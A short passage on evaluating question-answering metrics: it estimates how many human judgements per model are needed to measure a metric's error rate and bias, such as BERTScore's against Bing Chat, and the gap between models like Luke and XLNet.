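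The same check works for question answering if people judge a random sample of each model's answers. If a metric mislabels 15% of answers, 200 judgements per model are enough to estimate its average error to within about 5 points, and the difference in error between two models to within about 8. That is precise enough to reveal a bias like BERTScore's against Bing Chat. Measuring the difference to within 1 point would take more than 11,000 judgements per model, and even that wouldn't be precise enough to tell whether a lead as small as Luke's over XLNet is real.
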